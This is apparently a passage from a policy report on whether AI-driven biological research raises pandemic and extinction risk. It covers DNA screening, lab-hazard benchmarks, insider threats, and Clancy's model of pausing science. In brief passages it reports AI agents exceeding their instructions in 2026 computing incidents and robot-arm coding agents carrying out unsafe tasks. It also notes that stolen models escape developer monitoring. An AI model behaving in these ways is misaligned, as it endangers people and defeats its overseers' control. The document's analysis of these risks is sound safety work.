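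In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann expected any division of a technology into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. In a passage that Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together everywhere that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, which he thought worked for perhaps five years at a time.

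The essay on extinction risk makes a similar argument about biology and treats the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to attack compared with defending) as irrelevant. However, that balance still affects how high the risk goes, as the first section explained.

One of the essay's readers offered computer security as a counterexample. AI models can now find serious flaws in software, but defenders who get access to a model slightly before attackers can repair the flaws first. Another reader replied that there are good reasons to expect defence to win in most of computer security, but no such reasons in biology, where defenders may have to protect crops and wild ecosystems as well as people. The two fields also differ in how quickly defenders can act. A company can send a software update to millions of computers in a day, so a lead of a few weeks could be enough. The same lead could be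 nearly useless in biology, because a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics.

Clancy's reply to von Neumann is stronger. If AI is about to transform society, keeping defenders ahead for even a few years could be very valuable. The example from the start of this section supports Clancy. Giving protection a one-year head start reduces the total risk by only 5% at the normal pace of research, but by 39% if research and protection both move ten times as fast, because defenders make ten times as much progress in that year.

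Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, who developed Bostrom's idea of differential development in 2022, focus on changing the order in which technologies arrive. This doesn't require anyone to separate dangerous research from safe research completely. They distinguish technologies that make a risky activity safer, those that protect people from its effects, and those that provide the same benefit in a less dangerous way. For virus research, these could be better containment, a vaccine, and an experiment that answers the same question with a harmless virus. Each helps even if the dangerous knowledge arrives eventually.

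Economic models of AI development suggest how much a head start could help when safety takes time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that builds up safety knowledge month by month while its models become more capable. If development runs at full speed for 18 months, there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. To keep the final model's risk within a monthly limit, safety research must reduce its danger about 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months even if the company uses all its computers for safety. If the company does safety research first and then follows the same development path, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

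Protection can also be increased without slowing research. In a second model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety from research with taking it from paying customers. In the model, taking it from customers, most of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The equivalent in biology would be for governments to fund vaccine factories and disease monitoring from other spending while research continued at full speed.

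These figures come from one group's judgements about AI, so none of them applies to biology. The model also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power a company devotes to safety, not the total amount. In the model, a company with ten times as many computers therefore learns about safety no faster, which makes time unusually important. Defensive biology probably depends less on time, since AI can speed up the early stages of vaccine research.

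### Two attempts at restraint

Putting defence first may also require researchers to give up some projects. Mirror bacteria are the most encouraging example. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and natural organisms build their proteins from only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them unless new evidence shows that they would be safe.

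This restraint was unusually easy. The scientists thought nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade, so no company or laboratory had to abandon a working product. The dangerous research was also unusually easy to distinguish from the safer research. The scientists saw little benefit in mirror bacteria that researchers couldn't get more safely from individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, and they didn't ask anyone to stop work on those molecules.

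Von Neumann's objection still applies to the longer term. General progress in building artificial cells will make mirror bacteria easier to create, even if everyone involved has good intentions. The estimate of a decade also depends on research continuing at roughly its normal pace. At ten times that pace, a decade's progress would take one year, leaving governments very little time to turn a recommendation into law.

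Gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, is a harder case. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind. He signed the order the day before a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect, and gave officials 120 days to replace that policy. They missed the deadline in September 2025. The previous US pause began in 2014 and lasted more than three years, until officials introduced a new review system.

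At ten times the normal pace, biologists would complete more than 30 units of research while officials wrote a rule that slowly. Pausing the experiments until the rule is finished would spare the public the extra risk of letting them continue, but scientists would lose time and anyone who would have benefited from the results would have to wait.

A pause in the riskiest work is also well targeted in principle, because a few experiments probably carry most of the risk of an accidental pandemic. But an American funding rule doesn't bind a privately funded laboratory or a foreign government, so some of the work could move elsewhere. Scientists also disagree about which experiments count as dangerous. With mirror bacteria, researchers could agree on a clear limit before anyone's career depended on work beyond it.

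### Screening orders for DNA

DNA screening restricts access to materials without stopping research. Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is little trouble for most researchers, so it slows misuse much more than it slows science.

The technical side of screening can improve quickly. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of harmful proteins that existing screening software missed. The team had warned the companies involved before publishing, and a software update then caught most of the designs, though not all. In this case defenders got a head start like the one the essay's reader described in computer security, because the people who found the problem wanted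 to fix it.

The rules have changed more slowly. In 2024 the American government issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. President Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Better screening software does little good at a company that chooses not to use it, and someone with bad intentions needs to find only one such company. Researchers can update the software in months, but only governments can make every company screen, and nothing so far suggests that governments will move ten times as fast if biological research does.

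## Is research done by AI safer than the same research done by people?

No study appears to have measured whether biological research becomes safer when AI does it. A proper comparison would count accidents and misuse per experiment in automated laboratories and in ordinary ones doing the same work. But automated laboratories are too new to have much of a record, and few countries require ordinary laboratories to report accidents. We can only compare the ways AI might make research safer or more dangerous, and the evidence for some of these is thin.

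We need to estimate q, the risk of AI research per unit of progress divided by the same figure for human research. If q is 0.5, AI makes the same progress with half the risk.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test of how well people and AI models identify laboratory hazards. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with a robot's cameras and wrote 164 tasks for these scenes. The tasks ranged from harmless to so dangerous that a careful worker would refuse them. People scored 87.3 out of 100 for safety, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.7. On the more dangerous tasks, people judged the danger correctly 94.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 67.1% of the time, so the model was wrong about six times as often. The gap was smaller on multiple-choice questions (92% against 76%), which suggests that models are better at recalling safety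 rules than at applying them.

If misjudged hazards led directly to accidents, q would be about 6. That is much too pessimistic for a well-designed laboratory, where physical barriers and fixed limits on the machines would stop many bad plans. The test covered general laboratory hazards, not pathogens, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. However, an earlier test had a similar result. *LabSafety Bench* (Chawla and Zhang, 2024) reports that none of 19 models got more than 70% right when asked to identify hazards in realistic laboratory situations.

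### Fewer people at the bench

The best argument for AI research is that people cause most laboratory accidents. Chatham House blames avoidable human error for most accidents with the more dangerous pathogens. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, reached a similar conclusion from their work on the Gryphon Scientific assessment described earlier. They estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm than the fan was to fail. They took their rates of human error mainly from the aerospace and nuclear industries, because they found only one source that had measured such errors in biological laboratories.

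Canadian records are more direct evidence. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 confirmed exposures that affected 132 people, three quarters of them technicians. Most exposures had more than one cause, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column, on automation, is this report's judgement rather than a finding of the paper.

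| Cause | Share of exposures | Would automation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors, such as slips and cut corners | 62% | Mostly, except when people load, clean or repair the machines |
| Written procedures that were missing, wrong or ignored | 38% | Partly, since a robot doesn't ignore a procedure but will repeat a wrong one |
| Unsuitable or faulty equipment | 34% | No, and there would be more equipment to fail |
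| Poor training | 32% | Mostly |
| Poor supervision | 28% | No |
| Poor communication | 25% | Partly |

If automation had prevented every exposure that involved human factors and changed nothing else, 27 of the 71 would have remained, giving a q of about 0.4. For pandemics, q could be lower, because the best-known estimates of that risk start with an infected worker who carries a virus out of the building. A laboratory that nobody enters would remove this route, although a virus could still escape through waste or faulty ventilation.

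No current laboratory comes close to that. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) reports that enclosed machines reduce workers' exposure to dangerous substances, but conventional automated systems still rely on people for setup, supervision and frequent intervention. Ginkgo's staff likewise prepared and loaded the ingredients for GPT-5's experiments. The remaining human tasks may also be riskier than average, since a technician who opens a jammed machine could encounter an unexpected spill. Many of the Canadian exposures happened in hospitals and public health laboratories, so automating research would not automate the work that caused them.

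### Better records

Automated laboratories can record everything their machines do. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that matches each line of the robot's code with video and the history of each sample, so scientists can inspect a run afterwards. Before a run starts, the system simulates it and rejects plans that would break set limits, for example by overfilling a container or combining chemicals that react dangerously.

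Laboratories run by people are much worse than automated ones at recording and reporting accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the United States had no comprehensive system for recording accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, and that many institutions were reluctant to share what they knew. Even in Canada, where the law requires reports, the median delay between an exposure and its report was five days in 2024. An automatic record would also help investigators trace misuse, as long as nobody who controlled the system could alter it.

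Records improve safety only if someone examines them. The Ginkgo laboratory tested about 200 recipes a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, or about a full working day for two people. A laboratory ten times as busy would need about 20 reviewers, and the obvious way to save money would be to have another AI review the recipes.

### The same mistake in many laboratories

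Automated laboratories should follow good procedures more consistently than people do, because robots don't get tired or skip steps. But if one AI model runs a hundred laboratories, an error in its assessment of a hazard could affect all of them.

Shared errors are less of a problem for pandemic risk than they seem. Suppose each of a hundred laboratories has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one accident that year. If they all share the same flaw, there is a 1% chance that every laboratory has an accident, and otherwise none does. The average number of accidents is the same in both cases. Because a single accident could start a pandemic, independent errors would make one more likely than shared errors would. Shared errors could still make the worst year far worse, since health authorities might contain one outbreak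 but not a hundred.

The greater danger is that a shared error can defeat a safety check. If a scientist and the colleague who reviews her plan each miss one hazard in ten, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If one copy of a model reviews another copy's plan and has the same blind spots, together they still miss one in ten, so the review adds no protection even though it appears to.

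Human laboratories also repeat each other's mistakes, partly because they don't share what they learn. Ritterson and Casagrande compare this with aviation before 1974, when a TWA flight crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. American regulators then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, and by the mid-2010s the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s, though better aircraft presumably contributed too.

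A company that runs many laboratories with one AI model could send a correction to all of them in a day. But it would have to find the mistake first, and faster laboratories will do more experiments in the meantime.

### Insiders and the anthrax letters

A laboratory with fewer staff also has fewer people who could steal from it or use what they learned there in an attack. The main example of this danger is the anthrax letters of 2001. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins died in 2008, while prosecutors were preparing their case, so no court tested the evidence.

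Part of that evidence was a genetic link between the bacteria in the letters and a flask that Ivins kept. The department's summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), described this link as "conclusively determined". The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), however, found the genetic results consistent with the flask as the source, but not proof of it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen separately, and investigators had not rigorously studied that possibility. The Council concluded that the available science could not by itself establish where the bacteria came from, and it took no view on Ivins's guilt.

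Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation, not on science alone (Justice Department, 2011). The Council had reviewed none of the traditional detective work, so its doubts weaken the scientific part of the case but do not show that the FBI had the wrong man.

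For judging insider risk, the source of the anthrax bacteria matters more than the attacker's identity. The bacteria belonged to a strain that laboratories around the world used for research, so the attacker probably had access to a laboratory or got them from someone who did. The case is good evidence that an insider might attack, but because anthrax rarely spreads between people, it is much weaker evidence that an insider could cause mass death.

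If automation let a laboratory do the same work with 10 people instead of 100, each person would control ten times as much of it. The risk from insiders would fall to a tenth if each person could do only as much harm as before, but it would stay the same if that harm grew in proportion to the work they controlled. Automation also creates new insiders, such as the engineers who can change a model's instructions or switch off its safety filters.

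### Can a refusal replace a conscience?

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. If this training worked perfectly, an AI scientist would be safer than a human one, because no employer can be sure that every member of staff would refuse. In practice, models do not refuse reliably. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models that controlled a robot arm, and none refused any of the unsafe tasks. Companies are stricter about biology than about everyday hazards, so this result may be weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a request involving a pathogen.

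A human colleague who refuses to help with a weapon may also report the request to the police, whereas someone refused by a model can often try again. A model that refuses 99 requests in 100 would probably help someone who could ask 300 times, unless the company noticed the pattern and closed the account. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* similarly argues that AI systems in high-risk biology should report dangerous developments as well as resist them.

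### A workforce that can talk

Insiders are a danger when one person can carry out an attack. But if an attack takes thousands of people, any of them might refuse to take part, leak documents or defect, which can make insiders a safeguard. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows both the strength and the limits of this safeguard.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates that Biopreparat, the programme's supposedly civilian arm, employed about 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. The defence ministry employed another 15,000 and the agriculture ministry about 10,000.

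Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. According to his obituary, The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he was the first to alert Western intelligence to the extent of the Soviet programme, and his information led American and British leaders to confront Moscow. Kenneth Alibek, a more senior official, defected in 1992. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, told Congress that he had been Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years, responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities. Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* raises doubts about some of his later claims but reports that officials still valued his description of the programme.

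These defections revealed what satellites and treaties had not, but they came very late. If the programme had 65,000 staff throughout, they had worked more than a million person-years between 1972 and Pasechnik's defection. Managers told many of them that the work was civilian or defensive, and the state made it hard to leave the country, so few people had both the knowledge and the opportunity to expose the programme. Exposure also didn't settle whether it ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation afterwards "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because Russia may have kept parts of it.

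This protection depends heavily on the number of people involved. Suppose that each person who understands a secret programme has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it. A programme with 1,000 such people has about one chance in 22,000 of staying secret for ten years, while a programme with ten has a 90% chance. The Soviet record suggests that the real rate can be far below 0.1% in a police state, but the effect of size would be similar. If AI let ten people do the work of thousands, a government could run a weapons programme with almost nobody who could expose it.

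Models might take over this role if they refused to work on weapons. Copies of the same model share the same training, so their refusals wouldn't be independent. If the model refused reliably, every copy would, which would be better protection than the Soviet workforce ever gave. But anyone able to retrain the model, including a government that controls it, could remove its training to refuse from every copy, whereas the Soviet state could never be certain that 9,000 scientists and engineers would all comply.

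The anthrax case and the Soviet case therefore support different conclusions only because they involve different numbers of people. Replacing staff with AI reduces the danger from attacks that one insider could already carry out, but it increases the danger from attacks that used to need a large organisation, including the kinds most likely to cause mass death.

### Remote access, theft and agents that go too far

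To work in a traditional laboratory, a person has to get a job, go through training and turn up every day among colleagues who might notice something odd. But many automated laboratories accept instructions over the internet. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that automation lowers the barrier to misuse as well as to legitimate research, and says that current biosecurity policy doesn't address this.

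Remote access also lets a laboratory check every request, because each one arrives as text. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that these laboratories stop requests that seem too dangerous and pass sensitive ones to a human committee. It also warns that securing these laboratories may not be enough if customers can send the work to unregulated equipment elsewhere. DNA screening has the same weakness, as the last section explained.

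*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also predicts that automated research facilities will become targets for spies working for states or companies. Someone who steals a laboratory's notes still needs scientists who can use them, but a capable AI model can do the scientists' work, and a thief can run as many copies as their computers allow. The thief would still need a laboratory, so a stolen model would be most useful to a state or a large company. The developer's monitoring and safety filters would no longer apply to the stolen copies.

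An AI agent could also do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Agents went beyond their instructions in several incidents in 2026, all in computing rather than biology. Homeland Security News Wire says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents have had control of a biological laboratory. The computing incidents still matter for biology if they were caused by a general tendency to pursue a goal by any available means, because a model with that tendency might break a safety rule to finish an experiment.

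### How much safer would AI have to be?

Even if AI research is safer per unit, it can raise the risk by being faster or by leading people to do more research. Suppose each unit of AI research carries q times the risk of the same research done by people, AI makes research m times as fast, and people do v times as much research in total. Compared with research done by people, the yearly transition risk is then mq times as high, and the total transition risk is vq times as high.

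| | m | q | v | Yearly risk, compared with human research | Total risk, compared with human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is twice as safe, same amount of research | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 times | 0.5 times |
| AI is twice as safe, three times the research | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| AI is ten times as safe, three times the research | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | The same | 0.3 times |
| AI is half as safe, three times the research | 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 times | 6 times |

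AI lowers the yearly risk only if q, its risk relative to people doing the same research, is below 1/m, where m is the speed-up. It lowers the total risk only if q is below 1/v, where v is the factor by which the total amount of research grows. With a tenfold speed-up and three times as much research, AI would have to be more than ten times as safe as people to reduce the risk in a given year, but only more than three times as safe to reduce the total.

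In the earlier worked example, the transition risk from 100 units of research added up to 0.05, or a 4.9% probability of catastrophe. If AI halves the risk per unit but people use it to do 300 units in thirty years, the transition risk adds up to 0.075, or 7.2%. The extra 0.025 could still be worth accepting if the additional research ended the state risk of 0.1% a year after thirty years instead of a hundred, since that would remove 0.07. But the additional research would raise the total risk if the extra 200 units created enough lasting new dangers.

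We have good reason to expect v to be above 1. People usually buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, and AI may make it worth investigating questions that no human team would have had time for. But v depends on what we are comparing. For a fixed list of discoveries, v is 1 by definition, since AI only completes the same list sooner. Over a whole century, it could be much higher. If one person says that AI halves the risk of research and another says that it raises the total, they may simply be assuming different values of v.

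Looking only at individual experiments can also make q seem too low, because automated laboratories often make progress by trying many options. If AI needs five times as many experiments as people for the same progress, and each is half as dangerous, q is 2.5, not 0.5. The extra experiments make no practical difference when they are harmless, as Ginkgo's were, but they would matter a great deal for work with dangerous pathogens. Better computer models could lower q if they let researchers skip dangerous experiments.

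Speed can also raise q. If ζ is 1.3, the top of the range suggested earlier for laboratory accidents, a tenfold speed-up doubles the risk per unit. An AI laboratory with half the risk per unit of a human one at the normal pace would then be no safer per unit than the human one when it worked ten times as fast. With v = 3, its total transition risk would be three times the human level.

### People directing AI

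In most research done with AI over the next few years, people will probably choose the goals and keep the results, while AI plans and analyses many of the experiments. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* still treats human judgement as essential for interpreting ambiguous results and setting the overall direction.

Research done by people and AI together could be safer than research done by either alone if they caught each other's mistakes. In the test by Sun and colleagues, people misjudged 5.5% of the more dangerous tasks and GPT-5.2 misjudged 32.9%. If their errors were independent and either could stop an experiment, a dangerous plan would get past both only 1.8% of the time. If people trusted the model instead of checking it, they would miss 32.9%, about six times as many as they would on their own. Chawla and Zhang warn about this kind of overtrust.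 Whether AI makes a laboratory safer may therefore depend more on whether staff have time to check its plans than on how good the model is. A laboratory that adopts AI to go faster will be tempted to cut that time first.

A programme that uses both people and AI can also be riskier than one that uses either alone. A team of ten with a capable AI has few members who might expose a secret project, but any of them might still misuse its results. Risk might therefore rise as AI replaces the first nine tenths of the staff and fall only when it replaces the rest.

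The effects are probably small at present. Today's overall speed-up is at most about 1.3 times, and because there is so little evidence, any q from 0.8 to 1.5 seems plausible. The yearly transition risk would then be between about 1 and 2 times its level without AI. At that speed-up, the risk would fall only if q were below 0.77.

Making experiments safer doesn't reduce the risk that people will later misuse what was learned. In the earlier example of a published experiment, the risk of an accident and the risk of misuse over fifty years were each 0.05%. If AI halved the accident risk, the combined risk would fall only from 0.1% to 0.075%, and even eliminating accidents would leave 0.05%. Defences can make knowledge less dangerous, and laboratories can restrict access to their riskiest results. The essay discussed in the first section therefore goes too far in concluding that faster biology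 would be safe only if no human could use the new knowledge, which would probably mean leaving all of science to AI. But it is right that an AI scientist's good behaviour can't protect the public from people who misuse its findings.

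## Is it better to hurry through the dangerous period or to delay it?

Faster biological research could raise the risk of a catastrophe and still be worthwhile, because science also makes people richer and healthier. Clancy compares these effects by asking what would happen if the world paused science for one year. The pause would delay both the time of perils and the benefits of new discoveries.

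### The price of a one-year pause

In the simplest version of the model, a parent knows that on the day her child is born, small groups will become able to make devastating new viruses. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. The parent can't prevent this, but she can delay it for a year by pausing science. If she lets science continue, her child spends one more year in danger. If the child died that year, the child would lose a lifetime of wellbeing, U, and the grandchild who would have enjoyed another U would never be born. The expected loss from the extra year of science is therefore 2dU.

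Discoveries take decades to improve ordinary lives, so only the grandchild benefits. Suppose the extra year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a share x through higher income and a share y through longer life. The parent should let science continue if

2dU < (x + y)U

or, in other words, if d is below (x + y)/2.

To estimate x, Clancy uses a scale on which a healthy year at today's income counts as 2 and a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%, which adds 0.0025 to that 2, so x is 0.125%. For y, he starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which makes y 0.261%. The break-even value of d is then about 0.2% a year. If the parent also cares about her great-grandchildren, three lives are at stake and two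 of them benefit, so the break-even value rises to about 0.26%.

Longer lives account for two thirds of the benefit, and the 56% figure is largely an assumption. If science contributed only half as much to longer lives, the break-even value would fall to about 0.13%. Clancy allows for errors of this size and puts the plausible range at 0.1% to 0.4%.

In his fuller models, which add realistic timing, the danger begins after 15 years, but the average person waits 74 years for the benefits, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world. Each year there is also a 2% chance that the world changes so much, for example because AI transforms the economy, that past trends no longer help to predict anything. The chance that past trends still hold is 74% when the danger begins but only 22% when the benefits arrive. These assumptions make science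 look less worthwhile, yet the break-even value falls only to 0.1545%. A version with more realistic health gains, which shrink as people approach the limits of the human lifespan, gives 0.1315%.

For comparison, The Economist estimated that COVID-19 caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, or 0.13% of humanity. New biological dangers would have to kill about that many people every year, on average, for a pause to be worthwhile. The break-even value barely depends on when the danger starts. In the first of the two fuller models, it would still be 0.132% if the danger began next year instead of in 15 years.

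The model treats the danger as a state risk that begins sooner if science goes faster, so it leaves out accidents during research. Including them would not change the answer much. The highest estimate in the earlier section on accidents was a 0.4% chance per year of a pandemic from work on modified influenza viruses. If each such pandemic killed 1% of humanity, a year of research would add 0.004 percentage points to the average person's chance of dying.

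Applying the model to AI is harder, because AI might add decades of progress instead of a single year. In the model, the danger arrives in one jump around 2037. If AI added ninety years of biology over the next decade, it would bring ninety years of benefits forward but could bring the danger forward by only about ten years. This makes a large acceleration look much better than a small one, but only because the model includes a single jump. If later discoveries kept creating new dangers, the harms would grow along with the benefits.

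### From forecasts to a death rate

Nobody in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast d directly, so Clancy inferred it from their other answers. He first estimated what they expected in a world that AI had not transformed. The experts gave a 25% chance of AI-style explosive growth (more than 15% in a year) by 2100, and their answers implied about a 5% chance of extinction from something other than an engineered pandemic. Clancy assumed that either event would rule out later pandemics. Excluding those futures raised the experts' forecast of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6%.

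He then looked for a single jump in the annual risk that would fit the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. The experts' forecasts fit a rise in the annual chance of such a pandemic from 0.18% to between 0.5% and 0.6% around 2037. The superforecasters' forecasts fit a rise from 0.04% to 0.08% around 2038. He also assumed a death toll for each kind of pandemic. The experts' figures give the following results.

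| Share of humanity killed | Average Clancy assumes | Chance per year before the jump | Chance per year after it | Added yearly mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 2% | 0.16% | 0.49% | 0.0066% |
| 10–99.9% | 20% | 0.022% | 0.067% | 0.0091% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.023% | 0.0228% |
| Total | | | | 0.0385% |

The same method gives 0.0021% for the superforecasters. Both figures are far below the break-even values, so continuing with science is better under either estimate. The danger would cancel a little under a third of the benefits of science by the experts' estimate, and almost none by the superforecasters'.

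Clancy's assumed death tolls are low for such wide ranges, but higher ones would not reverse the result. If the first two kinds of pandemic killed 5% and 50% of humanity on average, the experts' total would rise to about 0.06%, still less than half the lower break-even value. A more serious weakness is that there were only 14 biosecurity experts, at least two of whom put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 above 25%.

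Extinction makes up almost three fifths of the experts' total. At this stage, the model counts extinction only as the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

### How much future is at stake

If extinction also destroys everything that would have come later, one more year of danger costs much more. Clancy adds a term for this loss:

d_x × (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d_x)) × E[V*]

Here d_x is the yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils, p is the 98% chance that the current era lasts another year, and E[V*] is the expected value of everything after the current era. The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity survives until then, which is about 99% even with the experts' figures. The extra loss from a year of science is therefore roughly the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future.

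Clancy measures that value in years of the whole world's present welfare. By the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about 8 days of that welfare in the model with realistic health gains, and about 39 days in the simpler one. The year of science also carries a one in 4,375 chance of extinction. Using the 8-day figure, delay is better if the future is worth more than roughly 95 years of present welfare (8 days times 4,375).

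| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly mortality | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Delay wins if the future is worth more than (realistic health gains) | 19,000 years | 95 years |
| Delay wins if the future is worth more than (simpler health gains) | 91,000 years | 470 years |

Whether delay is better can depend on how much someone discounts the distant future. Under Clancy's assumptions about growth, the future is worth about 130 present years at a discount rate of 1.1% a year, the lowest in American government guidance from 2023. At that rate, delay is better in only one of the two models using the experts' figures. At a rate of 0.2%, the future is worth about 1,750 present years, and delay is better in both models using the experts' figures but in neither using the superforecasters'.

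Tournament participants also estimated how long humanity would last and how many people were still to be born. Bridget Williams, who summarised the answers with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert expected extinction in the year 6261, after another 135 billion births, and the median superforecaster in the year 15,000, after another 500 billion. At today's life expectancy and standard of living, those future lives would be worth about 1,200 years of present world welfare on the experts' forecast and 4,500 on the superforecasters'. By their own forecasts, the experts should therefore prefer delay, while the superforecasters should prefer science.

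However, medians leave out small chances of an enormous future. The superforecasters' 90% range for future births went up to 100 trillion. If that means a 5% chance of at least 100 trillion people, that chance alone is worth about 45,000 years. Delay would then be better even on the superforecasters' figures, if health gains shrink as expected. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities by vast populations will therefore find it hard to justify faster science in this model. Someone who counts only people already alive will reach the opposite conclusion, because the basic model already includes their deaths and still favours science.

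### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments better, gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the fifth who were worst gave 7%.

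He also suspects the experts of general pessimism. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third who worried least gave 0.01%. Natural risks like these don't depend on AI, so the gap is decent evidence that temperament affects the forecasts, but it doesn't show which temperament is more accurate. Clancy argues that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while forecasting contests correct excessive optimism. That is plausible, but superforecasters get little practice with events that have never happened.

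His evidence from past performance is thinner. In a 2014 report, experts forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one took place.

Later results don't clearly favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy wasn't clearly related to their views on long-run risk. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. This matters for biology because much of the expected danger depends on AI.

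The superforecasters did better at predicting the results of the trial with beginners described earlier. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median superforecaster expected 16% of participants with AI to complete the core tasks, while the median virologist expected 40%. The true figure was about 5%. Together, these results suggest that superforecasters underestimate how fast AI improves and that biologists overestimate how much it helps in a laboratory. It is still far from certain which group is right about extinction.

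Clancy combines his three in four odds with an even chance that new discoveries still affect when the danger begins and an even chance that faster science can't end it sooner. He concludes that the chance we live in a world where faster science isn't worth the extinction risk is only about 6%. He admits this doesn't settle the matter, because the losses in such a world could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he declines to do the calculation.

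Roughly, a 6% chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right is equivalent to a risk of about 0.0014% a year, nine times the superforecasters' figure. If that were the only effect on extinction, delay would be better once the future was worth between 2,000 and 9,000 present years. But Clancy's odds also imply an equal 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science shortens the time of perils. The gains in that case could cancel the losses, so the decision depends mostly on whether research can end the time of perils.

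### If the knowledge is already out

Pausing biology would not postpone the danger if scientists have already published everything a dangerous group would need and the group is only waiting for better AI or cheaper equipment. In this variant of Clancy's model, continuing with science is better at every level of danger, because science would still make people richer and healthier.

Some of the most pessimistic forecasts fit this variant best. Clancy examined a forecast close to that of the most worried tenth of biosecurity experts, with a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2030 and 10% by 2050. This implies an annual risk of about 0.75% before 2030 and less than half that over the following twenty years. Someone with these beliefs thinks the danger has already begun, so they have less reason to want a pause than a more moderate expert who expects it to begin in 2037.

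The variant is most convincing for pandemics that kill around 1% of humanity, where science comes out ahead in Clancy's model anyway. It is less convincing for extinction, because if nobody can yet make a pathogen that kills everyone, as *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* assumes, a pause would still delay the worst danger.

### If research can end the danger

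In Clancy's main model, only a change from outside ordinary science, such as AI transforming society, ends the time of perils. In his other variant, research can also end it, so a faster pace can shorten people's exposure, as with any state risk.

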